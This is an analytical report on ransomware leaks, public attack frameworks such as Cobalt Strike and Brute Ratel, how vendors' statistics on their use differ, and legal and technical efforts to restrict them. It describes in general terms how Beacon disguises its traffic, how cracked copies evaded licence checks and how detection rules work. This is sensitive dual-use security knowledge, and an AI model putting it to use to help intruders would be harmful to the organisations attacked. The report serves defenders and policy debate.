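Ransomware payments fell at first after the Babuk leak, which suggests that the leaked code did not quickly produce more successful attacks. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, estimated payments at almost $1 billion in 2021, under $600 million in 2022, more than $1.1 billion in 2023 and about $800 million in 2024. The number of victims named on gangs' leak sites rose from about 2,700 in 2022 to about 4,000 in 2023, according to the security company Palo Alto Networks. Trackers recorded another sharp rise in named victims in 2025, while payments stayed below their 2023 peak.

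Other events explain much of this pattern. Payments fell in 2022 as the war disrupted gangs and Conti collapsed. In 2023 the Cl0p gang exploited a previously unknown flaw in the file-transfer program MOVEit to steal data from more than 2,000 organisations, mostly without ransomware. In February 2024 police from several countries seized LockBit's servers, and the following month the rival gang ALPHV shut down after collecting a $22 million ransom and cheating the affiliate behind the attack. Their affiliates joined other gangs, which kept the number of victims high. Recorded Future (2025) also cites Operation Endgame, an international police campaign that began in May 2024, and a series of unusual arrests by the Russian authorities.

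Both counts also miss many of the people whom the leaks should have helped most. A small operator who negotiates by email and has no leak site never appears in the victim totals, and payments to him are counted only if someone identifies his cryptocurrency address. An increase in small attacks could therefore have gone largely unrecorded. A similar problem weakened the count of Zeus botnets.

Counting new gangs doesn't settle the matter either, because gangs often change names. Conti was largely Ryuk renamed, and Babuk Locker 2.0 used one gang's name and another's software. Some newcomers do start from public code. *Yurei & The Ghost of Open Source Ransomware* (Check Point Research, 2025) found that Yurei, a gang that appeared in September 2025, had made only minor changes to an open-source ransomware program. But without that program, Yurei could have used the LockBit builder or the older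 Babuk or Hidden Tear code. Each release since 2015 has therefore added less for a beginner attacking Windows.

The 77 samples without LockBit's name and the Linux programs built by small groups are good evidence that the leaks changed who carried out some attacks. It is unknown whether those people would otherwise have joined a gang as affiliates, committed another crime or given up. For the experienced ones, joining a gang seems the most likely alternative. If so, the leaks mostly moved their attacks from one name to another.

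### What defenders gained

Defenders gained most from private keys carelessly left in the leaked Babuk archive. The keys belonged to some of the victims, and the antivirus company Avast used them in a free decryption tool in 2021, according to TechTarget. The tool did not work for Tortilla, whose operator had his own key. Cisco Talos later obtained his decryptor, extracted the key and gave it to Avast, which added it to the tool in January 2024. Talos says it also passed information to the Dutch police, who arrested him. By then Avast had blocked more than 5,600 Babuk attacks, but that count starts from the gang's first appearance, so it includes some attacks from before the leak (Avast, 2024).

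The leaked LockBit builder contained no victims' keys, because it generates new ones each time it is used. In 2024, police seized LockBit's keys and released a decryption tool for its victims. Kaspersky tested the tool on files that independent groups had encrypted with the leaked builder, and it failed on most of them, according to Securelist. Those groups had never shared their keys with LockBit, so the police had no copies.

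The builder did help analysts. LockBit heavily protected its finished programs against reverse engineering, and some would not run without a password, but the builder had no such protection. By studying it, Kaspersky's researchers learned how the settings were stored and could read them from other samples, including the 396.

The leaks made attribution harder. Before them, a gang's private ransomware was fairly good evidence of who was responsible. Investigators now have to rely more on the ransom note, the contact address and how the attackers behaved inside the network, and criminals can fake at least the first two. Trend Micro described a group it called Spacecolon that used LockBit's name, imitation addresses and a similar leak site in November 2023. A company deciding whether to pay could no longer assume from the note that LockBit held the decryption key.

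## How many real intrusions use public attack tools, 2019–2026

Ransomware gangs often take over a network with software that security testers published or sold. In 2019 security professionals argued over whether publishing such tools should stop, and the argument depended partly on how many real attackers used them. Companies have since reported shares ranging from 2 percent to more than half. Most of the spread comes from differences in what they counted, because some counted alerts or servers instead of intrusions. Some of it reflects a real decline after 2021 in the use of Cobalt Strike, the best known of these tools.

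### The dispute of 2019

The quarrel began on Twitter after the developers of PowerShell Empire announced an update and predicted that attackers would keep using it. Richard Bejtlich, a former chief security strategist at the security company FireEye, asked the developers, "SO WHY ARE YOU UPDATING IT?" Amit Serper, a security specialist, answered that defenders improve only when testers attack them realistically. If state-backed hackers couldn't use Empire, he wrote, "they'll create something unknown for themselves". Miessler reprinted the exchange in *Comparing Offensive Security Tooling and Gun Control*.

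Andrew Thompson of Mandiant, a company now owned by Google that investigates break-ins, then widened the dispute with an essay. He accepted that testing systems by attacking them improves security and requires tools, but he saw "no viable justification" for publishing those tools on the open internet. A blogger quoted that phrase in *Misconceptions Regarding "Offensive Security Tools"* (2019) and argued the opposite. The blogger wrote that small organisations need free tools to find their own weaknesses, and that any limit on distribution would fail because most Cobalt Strike servers were already running cracked copies (copies with the licence check removed) and thieves had stolen even the NSA's private tools. The blogger also argued that attackers who use popular tools are more likely to get caught.

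In *Security community tools help intruders*, Bejtlich argued that intruders used to have to write their own tools, and that testers now do this work for them. Only a few groups could once build advanced tools, and they attacked a limited set of targets, but a published tool is available to every criminal and so puts everyone at risk. Published tools also make it harder for governments to identify and indict attackers, he wrote, because anyone could be using them. He thought it pointless to ask researchers to keep their work private, so he asked them instead to publish advice on detecting each tool when they release it.

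Other writers raised points that neither camp had stressed. In *Should there be restrictions on the release of hacking tools?*, scriptjunkie (2019) listed arguments on both sides, including that shared code lets people without money learn the trade and prove their skill. In *Utilitarian Nightmare*, Caudill (2020) treated release as an ethical decision for each researcher.

Miessler came closest to identifying what the two sides disagreed about, which was whether defenders could learn from a released tool and improve. He favoured release where they could and was willing to discuss controls where they could not. Bejtlich evidently thought that most organisations could not. He cited a 2018 survey by the research company Gartner in which 35 percent of organisations with a chief information officer had no security staff, and so nobody to learn from the tools.

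Bejtlich's point about cost can be true of some attackers and Serper's point about substitution true of others, so it matters who uses public tools and how many intrusions depend on them. Paul Litvak of the Israeli company Intezer, who set out to collect data on this, wrote that "very little evidence actually exists to support either viewpoint" (Litvak (2020), in *VB2020*).

### How Cobalt Strike works and how criminals got it

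Cobalt Strike is a post-exploitation framework that went on sale in 2012 to security testers who wanted more than Metasploit offered. After breaking into a computer, the user installs a program called Beacon. Beacon periodically contacts the user's command-and-control server, through ordinary web traffic or lookups of website names, and carries out any instructions it finds there. It can run commands, copy files, record keystrokes, take screenshots, collect passwords and search the network for other machines. It can also relay traffic, so the user can reach other computers through the infected one.

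Much of Cobalt Strike's appeal is that users can easily disguise it. They write a profile that controls what the traffic from its Beacon implant looks like. The most popular profile imitates jQuery, code that millions of websites load. Recorded Future's *2025 Year in Review* (2026) reports that about half of the Cobalt Strike servers that used such profiles in 2025 used this one. Beacon can also run entirely in memory, leaving little evidence on the disk. Staff at an organization whose security testers use Cobalt Strike may mistake an intruder for a tester.

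Cobalt Strike's vendor checks who its buyers are. Attackers have got round this by buying through others, stealing licences or cracking trial versions, according to MITRE's *Obtain Capabilities* (2020), an entry in a public catalogue of attackers' methods. A cracked copy of version 4.0 began circulating in March 2020. Late that year someone posted decompiled source code on GitHub with the licence check disabled, according to Darktrace's *Detecting Cobalt Strike with AI*. Criminals could then run Cobalt Strike free and alter it. Cracked copies were still circulating widely in 2023, when Microsoft and the tool's owner went to court to shut down servers running them.

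Proofpoint's *Cobalt Strike* (2021) suggests that the tool spread to more kinds of attackers. Proofpoint, which filters email for companies, first saw attackers use Cobalt Strike in 2016. It attributed two-thirds of the campaigns it identified from 2016 to 2018 to state-backed groups or well-resourced criminals. From 2019 to the first half of 2021, it could attribute only 15 percent to any known group. The drop may mean that criminals with fewer resources had taken up the tool, but it fits Bejtlich's complaint about attribution equally well, because Proofpoint may have found it harder to tell the users apart.

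Capable groups kept using Cobalt Strike as it spread. A Russian intelligence service used it in the espionage campaign that became public in December 2020, after hiding a backdoor in SolarWinds' network-monitoring software. The agency could have written its own program, and it did customise the code that installed Cobalt Strike's Beacon implant.

### Litvak's map of groups and tools

Litvak looked for traces of open-source attack tools in malware that investigators had already linked to particular groups. He built a program that compiled each tool in many ways and recorded the patterns of machine code, then searched Intezer's malware database for those patterns. This method finds borrowed code even when an attacker has renamed the file or removed identifying text. The Daily Swig's *Malware cartographers offer their insights* (2020) reports that he checked 80 projects this way and added 29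 script-based tools from other companies' reports. Information Security Buzz (2020) gives the total as 129 tools rather than 109, so the count may have changed as he worked.

Groups most often reused memory-injection libraries, which run code inside another program so that no separate file appears. Programs for controlling other people's computers came second, led by Empire, PowerSploit and Quasar. Litvak worried more about complete frameworks and remote-control programs than about small libraries, because the larger tools contain everything an intruder needs. He questioned how beneficial it was to publish them, though he said that nobody had hard data on the benefits.

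He sorted the users by skill. The least able copied code without understanding it and often left in text that gave them away. More skilled attackers, mostly criminals, understood the tools and adapted them to work with their own. The most sophisticated, often working for governments, used public tools selectively. The Russian group Turla, for example, had used Metasploit for two years to first break into its victims' systems. If the victim noticed, Turla could withdraw, and investigators would find only a tool that thousands of other people used.

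The map shows that attackers at every level use public tools, but not how often they use them, because a group appears whether it used a tool once or in every attack. The map also covers only groups that somebody had identified, so it leaves out most petty criminals.

### What the companies counted

The published measurements count servers, email campaigns, alerts or investigated intrusions.

Some security companies scan the internet for command-and-control servers and identify the malware behind each one. In 2020 Recorded Future found more than 10,000 of these servers, belonging to at least 80 malware families. Cobalt Strike accounted for 1,441 and Metasploit for 1,122, together about 25 percent, according to *Cobalt Strike & Metasploit Tools Were Attacker Favorites in 2020* (Sheridan, 2021). Recorded Future also reported that Cobalt Strike's share of servers belonging to offensive security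 tools was about two-thirds in 2024 and just over half in 2025. These shares are higher mainly because they exclude all other malware. The company warns that it keeps adding tools to its search, which makes years hard to compare.

Proofpoint saw attackers' use of Cobalt Strike rise by 161 percent from 2019 to 2020, according to CyberScoop's *Cybercriminals are deploying legit security tools far more than before, researchers conclude* (2021). It declined to disclose the underlying numbers, so the rise could have been from about 10 campaigns to 26 or from 1,000 to 2,610. Proofpoint also reported that tens of thousands of organisations were targeted, but it was mostly counting emails on their way to people, few of whom would have opened the attachment.

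Elastic (2024), which sells security software, reported that offensive security tools caused about 54 percent of malware alerts on its customers' machines, and Cobalt Strike alone caused 27 percent. The share depends heavily on which operating systems are counted. In Elastic's previous report, tools such as Cobalt Strike and Metasploit made up 5.7 percent of all malware detections but about 68 percent of those on Windows, according to CybersecAsia's *The 2022 2023 cat and mouse cybercrime war continues*. The figures differ because about 91 percent of the detections came from Linux machines, where other malware dominated.

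Mandiant counts investigated intrusions, which comes much closer to measuring how often real intrusions use public tools. The 2026 edition of its annual report, published by Google Cloud, gives for each year since 2020 the share of investigations in which Mandiant found Beacon. These figures cover only targeted attacks that Mandiant's staff examined, not routine alerts.

The security company Sophos has counted both attack-tool files and cases. In the first quarter of 2023, Cobalt Strike accounted for about 20 percent of the attack-tool files that Sophos software recognised, according to Gallagher's *The Phantom Menace*. In 2022, Sophos investigators found Brute Ratel, a rival to Cobalt Strike, in only two cases.

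| Source | Period | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded Future, in Sheridan | 2020 | Servers controlling any malware | Cobalt Strike and Metasploit: 25% |
| Recorded Future | 2025 | Servers controlling offensive security tools | Cobalt Strike: just over 50% |
| Proofpoint | 2019 to 2020 | Attackers' use of Cobalt Strike, seen mainly in email | Up 161% |
| Elastic | 2024 report | Malware alerts on customers' machines | Offensive security tools: about 54% |
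| Gallagher | Early 2023 | Attack-tool files that Sophos detected | Cobalt Strike: about 20% |
| Gallagher | 2022 | Cases that Sophos investigated | Brute Ratel: 2 cases |
| Google Cloud | 2020, 2021, 2022 | Intrusions that Mandiant investigated | Beacon: 24%, 28%, 15% |
| Google Cloud | 2023, 2024, 2025 | Intrusions that Mandiant investigated | Beacon: 10%, 5%, 2% |

The companies' 2024 figures for Cobalt Strike differ widely but could all be correct. The tool accounted for about two-thirds of the offensive-tool servers, caused 27 percent of Elastic's alerts and appeared in 5 percent of Mandiant's investigations.

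### An example with 100 intrusions

Suppose, using invented numbers, that attackers break into 100 companies in a year. They use a public framework in 30 of the intrusions, and in 10 of those the framework is Cobalt Strike. In another 25 they use no framework but do use a smaller public attack tool such as Mimikatz. In the remaining 45 they use no public attack tool. In 20 of those they use private malware, and in the other 25 they rely on stolen passwords and software already on the victim's machines.

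Security companies have written many detection rules for the public frameworks, so suppose that each intrusion using a framework sets off eight alerts, each one using a smaller tool sets off four, and each of the other 45 sets off two. That makes 240 alerts from frameworks, 100 from smaller tools and 90 from everything else, 430 in all.

Now suppose someone scans the internet for control servers. Each intrusion that used a framework or private malware has its own server, for a total of 50. Professional testers run another 25 servers with the same frameworks, and these look the same in the scan as the criminals' framework servers. The scan finds nothing for the other 50 intrusions, because those attackers ran no control server.

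| What is counted | Total | From public frameworks | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusions | 100 | 30 | 30% |
| Alerts | 430 | 240 | 56% |
| Servers | 75 | 55 | 73% |

The share of intrusions that use public tools also depends on which tools count as public. It is 10 percent for Cobalt Strike alone and 55 percent with Mimikatz and similar programs included.

The assumption that frameworks set off more alerts is realistic. Recorded Future notes that open-source malware can be easier for security products to detect, and Litvak showed how to write detection rules from a tool's published code. Sheridan reported that Greg Lesnewich, an analyst at Recorded Future, called the amount of published advice on detecting Cobalt Strike and Metasploit a "hidden benefit to defenders". Private malware may set off no alert until somebody discovers it. Investigators may also record unfamiliar malware only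 as a generic threat, whereas known tools go into the statistics by name.

Other errors can make public tools look rarer than they are. A skilled attacker who rewrites Beacon may evade the rules and go uncounted. One server can support ten intrusions, while a single botnet can use hundreds of servers. Errors in the two directions partly offset each other, but nobody knows by how much, so Elastic's 54 percent can't be converted into a share of intrusions.

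### What replaced Beacon

Beacon was the malware Mandiant found most often each year from 2020 to 2024. In 2025 it fell to fourth place, according to Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* (2026). Google Cloud's published percentages for 2025 suggest a total of about 410 investigations, which would put Beacon in about eight of them. Beacon's decline since 2021 is far too large to be due to chance.

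No single program took Cobalt Strike's place among the 224 malware families Mandiant saw. The most common, GOLDVEIN.JAVA, appeared in only 3.2 percent of cases. Attackers claiming to be the Cl0p gang used this downloader (a program that fetches other malware) when they exploited a previously unknown flaw in Oracle's business software to steal data from many companies. Akira's ransomware came second with 2.9 percent. Its code overlaps somewhat with that of Conti, whose source code leaked in 2022, so public code may have contributed to it. JSPKIT, a web shell that anyone can download for free, came third with 2.4 percent, ahead of Cobalt Strike.

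Many intruders now avoid malware where they can. In ransomware cases, Mandiant found commercial and legitimate tools much more often than malware. The most common were RAR, which compresses files, and nltest, a Windows program that lists the servers managing a company's accounts. Google Cloud's chart puts each at about 7 percent of intrusions, but it may really show each program's share of all tool sightings. Seven percent seems low for programs supposedly more common than malware, when Akira's ransomware alone is at 15 percent. Sophos (2026) similarly traced 67 percent of its incidents to weaknesses such as stolen passwords or missing login checks, and noted that attackers often needed no new tools. The figure comes from 661 cases in 70 countries between November 2024 and October 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Ransomware activity peaks outside business hours* (2026).

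Other public frameworks picked up some of Cobalt Strike's users. AdaptixC2, a free framework for testers, appeared in 5 percent of Mandiant's ransomware cases in 2025, probably about three cases. It also entered Recorded Future's list of the twenty offensive tools with the most servers. RedGuard, which hides control servers from investigators, rose from about 2 to 5 percent on that list, and Supershell, another free framework, rose from under 0.5 to more than 2 percent. Security Today's *AI is Supercharging Old-School Cybercriminal Tactics* (2025) reports that Elastic's next annual study stressed a rise in generic malware, typically loaders that attackers had built with AI.

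Several causes probably contributed to Beacon's decline. Security products got better at detecting it. Attackers also moved to equipment that can't run those products, such as firewalls and the servers that host virtual machines. Beacon is mainly a Windows program, so it is of little use there. Between 2024 and 2025, espionage groups rose from 8 to 16 percent of the groups Mandiant encountered, while criminals fell from 55 to 41 percent, so part of that year's decline may come from a change in who was attacking Mandiant's clients. Court action against cracked copies began in 2023, so it can't explain the steepest fall, from 28 to 15 percent in 2022.

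Gallagher (2023) thought criminals were using Cobalt Strike even more than before, and Sophos had detected it thousands of times in the preceding months. The disagreement with Mandiant may arise because Sophos counted detections, while Mandiant counted intrusions it had investigated. The two companies also have different customers. In the cases behind Sophos (2026), 84 percent of the victims had fewer than 1,000 employees, while Mandiant is better known for investigating large companies and governments.

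Cobalt Strike may be declining among Mandiant's clients while remaining common elsewhere, which could explain why it still has so many servers. Recorded Future also tracked organisations communicating with offensive tools' servers in 2025. Brazil had about 24 percent of the victims and the United States 14 percent, followed by Hong Kong, China and Cambodia. Few victims in Brazil or those Asian countries are likely to hire Mandiant.

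Beacon's decline is relevant to the argument between Bejtlich and Serper. As the tool became easier to detect, intruders switched to other public tools, private malware or the victim's own software, much as Serper had predicted they would if Empire were unavailable. But dozens of free alternatives existed when they switched, so the switch does not show what they would have done if nobody had published any.

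### Why Brute Ratel did not spread

In 2022 many defenders expected Brute Ratel to replace Cobalt Strike. Its developer, Chetan Nayak, sold it for about $3,000 and advertised its ability to evade advanced security software. Ransomware gangs were using it by that summer, although Nayak insisted that criminals could not pirate it. In September someone in Ukraine uploaded a full copy of version 1.2.2 to VirusTotal.

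It then nearly disappeared from Sophos's records. Between September 2022 and March 2023, the company made fewer than 20 separate detections on its customers' machines, excluding tests, compared with thousands for Cobalt Strike. The few confirmed users were skilled attackers with specific targets. They included spies, allegedly linked to Russian intelligence, whom the Polish government identified in 2023.

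Price was probably one of the main reasons more attackers didn't switch from Cobalt Strike to Brute Ratel. Criminal sellers asked $4,000 for a recent version of Brute Ratel, or $2,250 a year plus a $500 set-up fee for a hosted service. Cracked copies of Cobalt Strike were free to download and still worked for most attackers. People on criminal forums also disliked Brute Ratel's interface, and attackers who already knew another tool had little reason to learn it.

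The upload of Brute Ratel to VirusTotal may have hurt criminals more than it helped them. Security companies studied the copy and wrote detection rules for it before many attackers had the program. This soon protected organisations with advanced security software, the only targets against which Brute Ratel was worth its price. Gallagher's data fit this account, since detections of Brute Ratel files jumped that autumn and then fell quickly. With Cobalt Strike, attackers had years to learn the tool before defenders caught up.

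Gallagher also thought that Nayak's efforts to stop further piracy might have worked, so that only attackers who could hide behind a front company could get newer versions. That could support controlling sales, but the other explanations are strong enough that the controls may have mattered little. Sophos may also have undercounted Brute Ratel attacks, because its products often block them at the script that installs the tool and record them as generic malware. Brute Ratel was still in use in 2025, when it was on Recorded Future's list of the top twenty offensive tools and among the three most common in Hong Kong.

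### The share by type of attacker

The evidence doesn't support a single percentage for all intrusions. For frameworks such as Cobalt Strike, Mandiant's cases give the best estimate. Cobalt Strike's Beacon appeared in 24 percent of the intrusions Mandiant investigated in 2020 and 28 percent in 2021, so the share involving any such framework was at least that high. In 2025 the share was much lower, perhaps 5 to 10 percent. Beacon appeared in 2 percent of cases that year, and no other framework was among the eight most common malware families, so each of the others must have appeared in about five cases or fewer.

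**Ransomware gangs** have probably relied on public frameworks more than any other well-studied group. Darktrace cites a figure of 66 percent for the share of ransomware attacks that used Cobalt Strike before its source code leaked in late 2020, but this seems to come from a single quarter of Cisco's incident response cases, so the average was probably lower. By 2025, AdaptixC2 was the only public framework among the six most common malware families in Mandiant's ransomware cases. Most of these gangs still use some public attack tool, such as Mimikatz or a network scanner, so Bejtlich's claim that "the majority of intruders operate publicly released tools" is probably true of them if such programs count as tools.

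**State-backed groups** use public tools when convenient, but most could do without them. The share of their intrusions that involve public tools is unknown. Nearly all the offensive tools that Recorded Future saw in 2020 had links to such groups or to advanced criminals, but this doesn't show how often those attackers used them. For long-term spying, state-backed groups often prefer private malware, such as the BRICKSTORM backdoor that Chinese-linked spies hid on network equipment in 2025, or no malware at all.

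**Less skilled criminals** probably depend on public tools most, but researchers have measured their use of them least, because these criminals rarely attack anyone who can pay for an investigation and many of their attempts fail at the first alert. In early 2023 Sophos's software recognised files from free tools such as PowerSploit, Empire and Metasploit far more often than Cobalt Strike, which hints at this dependence, although some of those files may have belonged to testers. Litvak also found the crudest copying among the least able attackers, for whom a free tool is most likely to decide whether an intrusion happens.

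## Attempts to limit released tools, 2007–2026

Less skilled criminals depend most on tools that other people have published, so limits on those tools should in principle hurt them first. Since 2007, governments, a code-sharing site, a software vendor and security companies have tried to impose such limits. The laws mainly worried researchers. Court orders and police action probably reduced the number of servers running cracked copies of Cobalt Strike, though independent counts do not confirm a fall as large as its owner claims. Detection rules cover the widest range of tools, but their effect is the hardest to measure.

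### Germany's offence of preparing hacking tools

In August 2007 Germany made it a crime to prepare for computer espionage by making, obtaining or passing on a program whose purpose is such espionage. The new law, § 202c of the criminal code, carried out part of a Council of Europe treaty and set a maximum penalty of one year in prison. It did not explain how to determine the purpose of a program such as a port scanner, which checks what services a computer offers and is equally useful to an intruder and to the computer's owner.

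Before a court had ruled on the law, the German developer of KisMAC, a program for testing wireless networks, stopped work on it, and the researcher Stefan Esser took his exploits for the programming language PHP off his website. A computer magazine tested the law by reporting the government's information security agency to prosecutors for linking to a password-cracking program. The prosecutors declined to pursue the case.

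In a legal guide for the antivirus association EICAR, Jlussi advised security staff to handle such programs carefully, document what they did and get the consent of the systems' owners. Stuckenberg, in an expert opinion for the Bundestag, had objected that the draft illogically punished preparing to break into a computer but not trying and failing.

The Federal Constitutional Court narrowed the offence on May 18, 2009. In *BVerfG 2 BvR 2233/07* (2009) it refused to admit three complaints against the law because the law did not cover what the complainants were doing, which was using such programs in security work, teaching or private life. A program falls under § 202c only if somebody developed or altered it to commit the crime and that intention is visible from the outside, so the fact that a criminal could use it is not enough. People who obtain actual malware to test systems with the owner's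 consent also commit no offence, because they are not preparing a crime.

This protected most researchers, but not all felt safe. In January 2013, a draft text for a Bundestag commission still mentioned uncertainty at security companies and universities, and recommended examining how the computer crime laws affected the search for security flaws (Bundestag, 2013).

There is no good evidence that the law reduced attacks. Prosecutors could already charge anyone who broke into a computer, so the law mainly helped when they found the tools before an attack. Most of the criminals in the cases described so far worked outside Germany. After the 2009 ruling, the law clearly covered a program like the Zeus builder, which its author wrote for theft, but probably did not cover tools like Metasploit, which security professionals were arguing about.

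### Export controls on intrusion software

The Wassenaar Arrangement is an agreement among about 40 countries to control exports of weapons and of civilian goods with military uses. In December 2013 its members added to the control list products that create, deliver or control "intrusion software", meaning software that gets past a computer's defences to extract data or change how programs run. They were responding to companies such as Gamma and Hacking Team, which had sold surveillance software to governments that spied on dissidents. The members also listed technology for developing intrusion software, which could include a researcher's explanation of a new exploit.

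The controls never applied to software that anyone could freely download, so Metasploit and Mimikatz were exempt. They affected researchers who shared their work privately more than those who published it. In 2015 Hewlett-Packard withdrew from a phone-hacking contest in Tokyo because of the cost of complying with Japan's version of the rules, which was an issue because participants would have handed over unpublished exploits. In May 2015 the US Commerce Department proposed rules that security companies said would require a licence even to discuss a flaw with a colleague abroad. The department received more than 260 comments, mostly hostile, and the United States asked the other members to change the controls.

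In December 2017 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control agreement, exempted technology shared to disclose a software flaw or respond to a cyberattack. This removed the most serious obstacle to researchers' ordinary work. The United States' own version of the controls took effect in March 2022.

The controls did affect some sellers of surveillance software. In 2023 German prosecutors charged four former managers of FinFisher, a company linked to Gamma, with exporting such software without a licence. FinFisher had become insolvent the year before. But export licensing does little to restrain people who never apply for a licence, such as the intruder who published Hacking Team's internal files in July 2015. Within days, criminals were using an exploit found in those files.

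### GitHub and the Exchange exploit

On March 2, 2021, Microsoft patched four flaws in Exchange, its email server software, that attackers were already using. Eight days later the Vietnamese researcher Nguyen Jang posted exploit code for them on GitHub, which Microsoft owns. GitHub removed the code within hours and told him it violated the site's rules, according to *GitHub's new policies allow removal of PoC exploits used in attacks* (Vumetric, 2021).

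Many researchers accused GitHub of protecting its owner's product. GitHub replied that its rules barred exploit code for flaws under active attack, according to TechRadar's *GitHub reveals cunning plan to identify malware and exploits hosted on platform*. Marcus Hutchins, who had stopped WannaCry, defended the removal because tens of thousands of servers still lacked the patch.

Nobody seems to have measured whether the removal prevented any attacks. Copies of the code remained available elsewhere, and Metasploit had its own module by the end of the month. Even a few days' delay could still have mattered, because owners were patching their servers unusually fast. Microsoft released a one-click protection tool on March 15 and reported a week later that 92 percent of Exchange servers were patched or protected. At most, GitHub's removal of the code kept the exploit from some of the less capable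 attackers while owners were patching.

GitHub asked for comments on a new policy in April and adopted it in June. The policy explicitly permits security tools with both good and bad uses, and GitHub promised to assume that people who publish such projects mean well, according to its *Updates to our policies regarding exploits, malware, and vulnerability research* (2021). The policy bans using the site in direct support of attacks that cause damage, for example to deliver malware to victims or to run a command-and-control server. If people are widely abusing a permitted tool in a current attack, GitHub may first require users to log in to see it, and may remove it only as a "last resort", The Hacker News (2021) reported.

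GitHub still had essentially this policy in July 2026. Under it, Jang's code would count as permitted research, but the attacks of March 2021 were widespread enough that GitHub could probably still have restricted it. GitHub would now have to consider a milder step first, such as requiring a login. That might deter very few people, since anyone can open an account, but it does stop malware from fetching the code automatically.

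### The campaign against cracked Cobalt Strike

Vetting buyers did not keep Cobalt Strike from criminals, because anyone could download the trial version immediately. Recorded Future traced the first unauthorised copies to that trial. Fortra bought the product in 2020 and later went to court, but by then vetting new customers could not affect the copies already in circulation.

On March 31, 2023, a federal court in New York allowed Microsoft, Fortra and Health-ISAC, a group that healthcare organisations use to share security warnings, to disrupt servers running cracked copies of Fortra's Cobalt Strike. The plaintiffs had linked ransomware spread with such copies to more than 68 attacks on healthcare organisations in more than 19 countries, according to Microsoft's *Stopping cybercriminals from abusing security tools* (2023). The attacks delayed some patients' chemotherapy. Fortra could complain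 that criminals were copying its software, and Microsoft could complain that they were misusing its code.

The order let the companies take over domain names and internet addresses, which cut infected computers off from the people controlling them but did not remove the program from anyone's computer. Microsoft had gone further against Citadel in 2013, when it sent infected machines a command to stop. Pallardy's *Microsoft Teams Up to Take Legal Action Against Cybercriminals* quoted Errol Weiss, Health-ISAC's security chief, who hoped the action would slow criminals down and make them distrust one another.

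Police followed in the last week of June 2024 with Operation Morpheus, led by Britain's National Crime Agency. They reported 690 IP addresses to 129 internet providers in 27 countries, and the providers had disabled 593 of them by the end of the week. The agency said criminals needed little skill or money to use cracked copies, partly because the legal product had free training guides and videos.

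In March 2025 Fortra announced that the number of unauthorised copies in use had fallen by 80 percent in two years. It also reported that the campaign had seized more than 200 domains and that the average time between finding a server and shutting it down was now less than a week in the United States and less than two weeks worldwide.

### Whether misuse fell by 80 percent

Fortra gave no starting number and did not explain how it counted. Digitpatrox reports that Fortra's figure refers to copies seen on an average day. Most independent trackers instead count every server they see over a year or half a year.

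| Source | What it counted | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Fortra | Unauthorised copies seen daily, 2023 to early 2025 | Down 80% |
| Bridewell | All Cobalt Strike servers seen in the year, 2023 to 2024 | From about 8,000 to just over 6,000 |
| Bridewell | The same, 2024 to 2025 | From just over 6,000 to 3,944 |
| Recorded Future | Detected Cobalt Strike servers, 2024 to 2025 | "Slight decline" |
| Spamhaus | Cobalt Strike control servers, late 2025 to early 2026 | Down 68% |

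Figures in the *2025 Cyber Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) and *2026 Cyber Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) from Bridewell, a British security company, show a fall of about a quarter in the first year and about half over two years. But another passage in the 2026 edition puts the 2025 total at more than 6,000, which would mean there was no fall that year.

When servers are shut down faster, daily counts can fall even as yearly counts rise. A criminal's server that runs all year appears in every daily count and once in the yearly count. If police shut down each of his servers after a week and he needs three weeks to set up another, his servers appear in only a quarter of the daily counts but add 13 to the yearly one. Fortra's figure of an 80 percent drop could therefore be accurate even though Bridewell found a much smaller one. Trackers such as Bridewell also count servers run by paying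 customers, while Fortra is better able to tell licensed copies from cracked ones.

The servers' locations make it harder to credit the campaign for all of the decline. China hosted about 45 percent of the Cobalt Strike servers Bridewell found in 2024, and servers there typically lasted up to a year, which suggests that neither hosting companies nor the police were interfering. No Chinese agency was named as taking part in Operation Morpheus. Yet by a rough calculation from Bridewell's percentages, the number of servers in China fell by about 38 percent in 2025, compared with about 27 percent in the United States, where takedowns were fastest. Cobalt Strike had also begun to appear less often in Mandiant's investigations before the court order.

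Some users moved to other tools. Sliver, a free framework published by the American security company Bishop Fox, rose from about 15 to 23 percent of the attack-tool servers Bridewell tracked, mostly because the total shrank. The number of Sliver servers grew from just over 2,000 to 2,381, while Cobalt Strike lost more than 2,000 servers if the lower figure for 2025 is correct.

Spamhaus' *Botnet Threat Update* (2026) shows a faster shift to Sliver. Spamhaus, which compiles lists of malicious internet addresses, found 58 percent more Sliver servers in the first half of 2026 than in the previous six months, and Sliver replaced Cobalt Strike as the most common family. The total number of control servers fell by 30 percent to 14,952.

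The campaign most likely made cracked copies less convenient in countries where providers cooperate, and added to a decline that had already begun. It did not end their use, and Recorded Future (2026) still listed Cobalt Strike's Beacon among the programs most often used after break-ins in the first half of 2026. Spamhaus was sceptical of police actions against malware in general, and repeated an old saying that takedowns without arrests produce smarter criminals.

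### Rules that recognise a program

Defenders can detect a released tool without anyone else's permission or cooperation. Every copy of a compiled program contains the same machine instructions, along with leftovers such as error messages and fixed numbers used in calculations. A detection rule lists several of these that are unlikely to occur together in any other program. Attackers can rename the file or change the server's address in seconds, but to change the routine that scrambles the program's messages, they need the source code or a good deal of reverse engineering, and must then test the result.

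Defenders could also identify Cobalt Strike servers by a stray space that the tool's built-in web server added to its replies until January 2019. The developer fixed this in an update, but people running older cracked copies didn't get the update and remained easy to find. Recorded Future combined several such signs, since any one of them could also appear on a legitimate server.

On December 8, 2020, FireEye announced that intruders, whom the US government later identified as Russian foreign intelligence, had stolen the tools its staff used for simulated attacks. The same day, it published more than 300 rules for detecting the tools and a list of 16 known flaws they exploited, so that system owners could patch those first. It said none of the tools exploited an unknown flaw.

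FireEye could write good detection rules quickly because it had the tools' source code. It also warned everyone at once, whereas the NSA had privately warned Microsoft in 2017. No widely reported attack has used the stolen tools. The rules may have had little to do with that, since the thieves had excellent tools of their own and had not published what they took. But the rules made the tools much less useful to anyone who might have received them later.

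In November 2022, Google released rules for Cobalt Strike to distinguish criminals from paying customers running the same program. Google's researchers collected 34 releases, from version 1.44 to 4.7, and wrote 165 rules that identify the exact version of each component. Cracked copies are usually at least one release behind the current one, so a defender can block the old versions without affecting testers with up-to-date licences. This works only if criminals don't crack new releases promptly, which gives Fortra a reason to keep strengthening its copy protection.

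It is hard to separate the effect of Google's rules from that of other improvements in security software. The rules also apply only to the files Google collected. Criminals who have the decompiled source code can rewrite the parts that the rules match, although most seem to change as little as they can, as users of the leaked LockBit builder did.

### What each measure relied on

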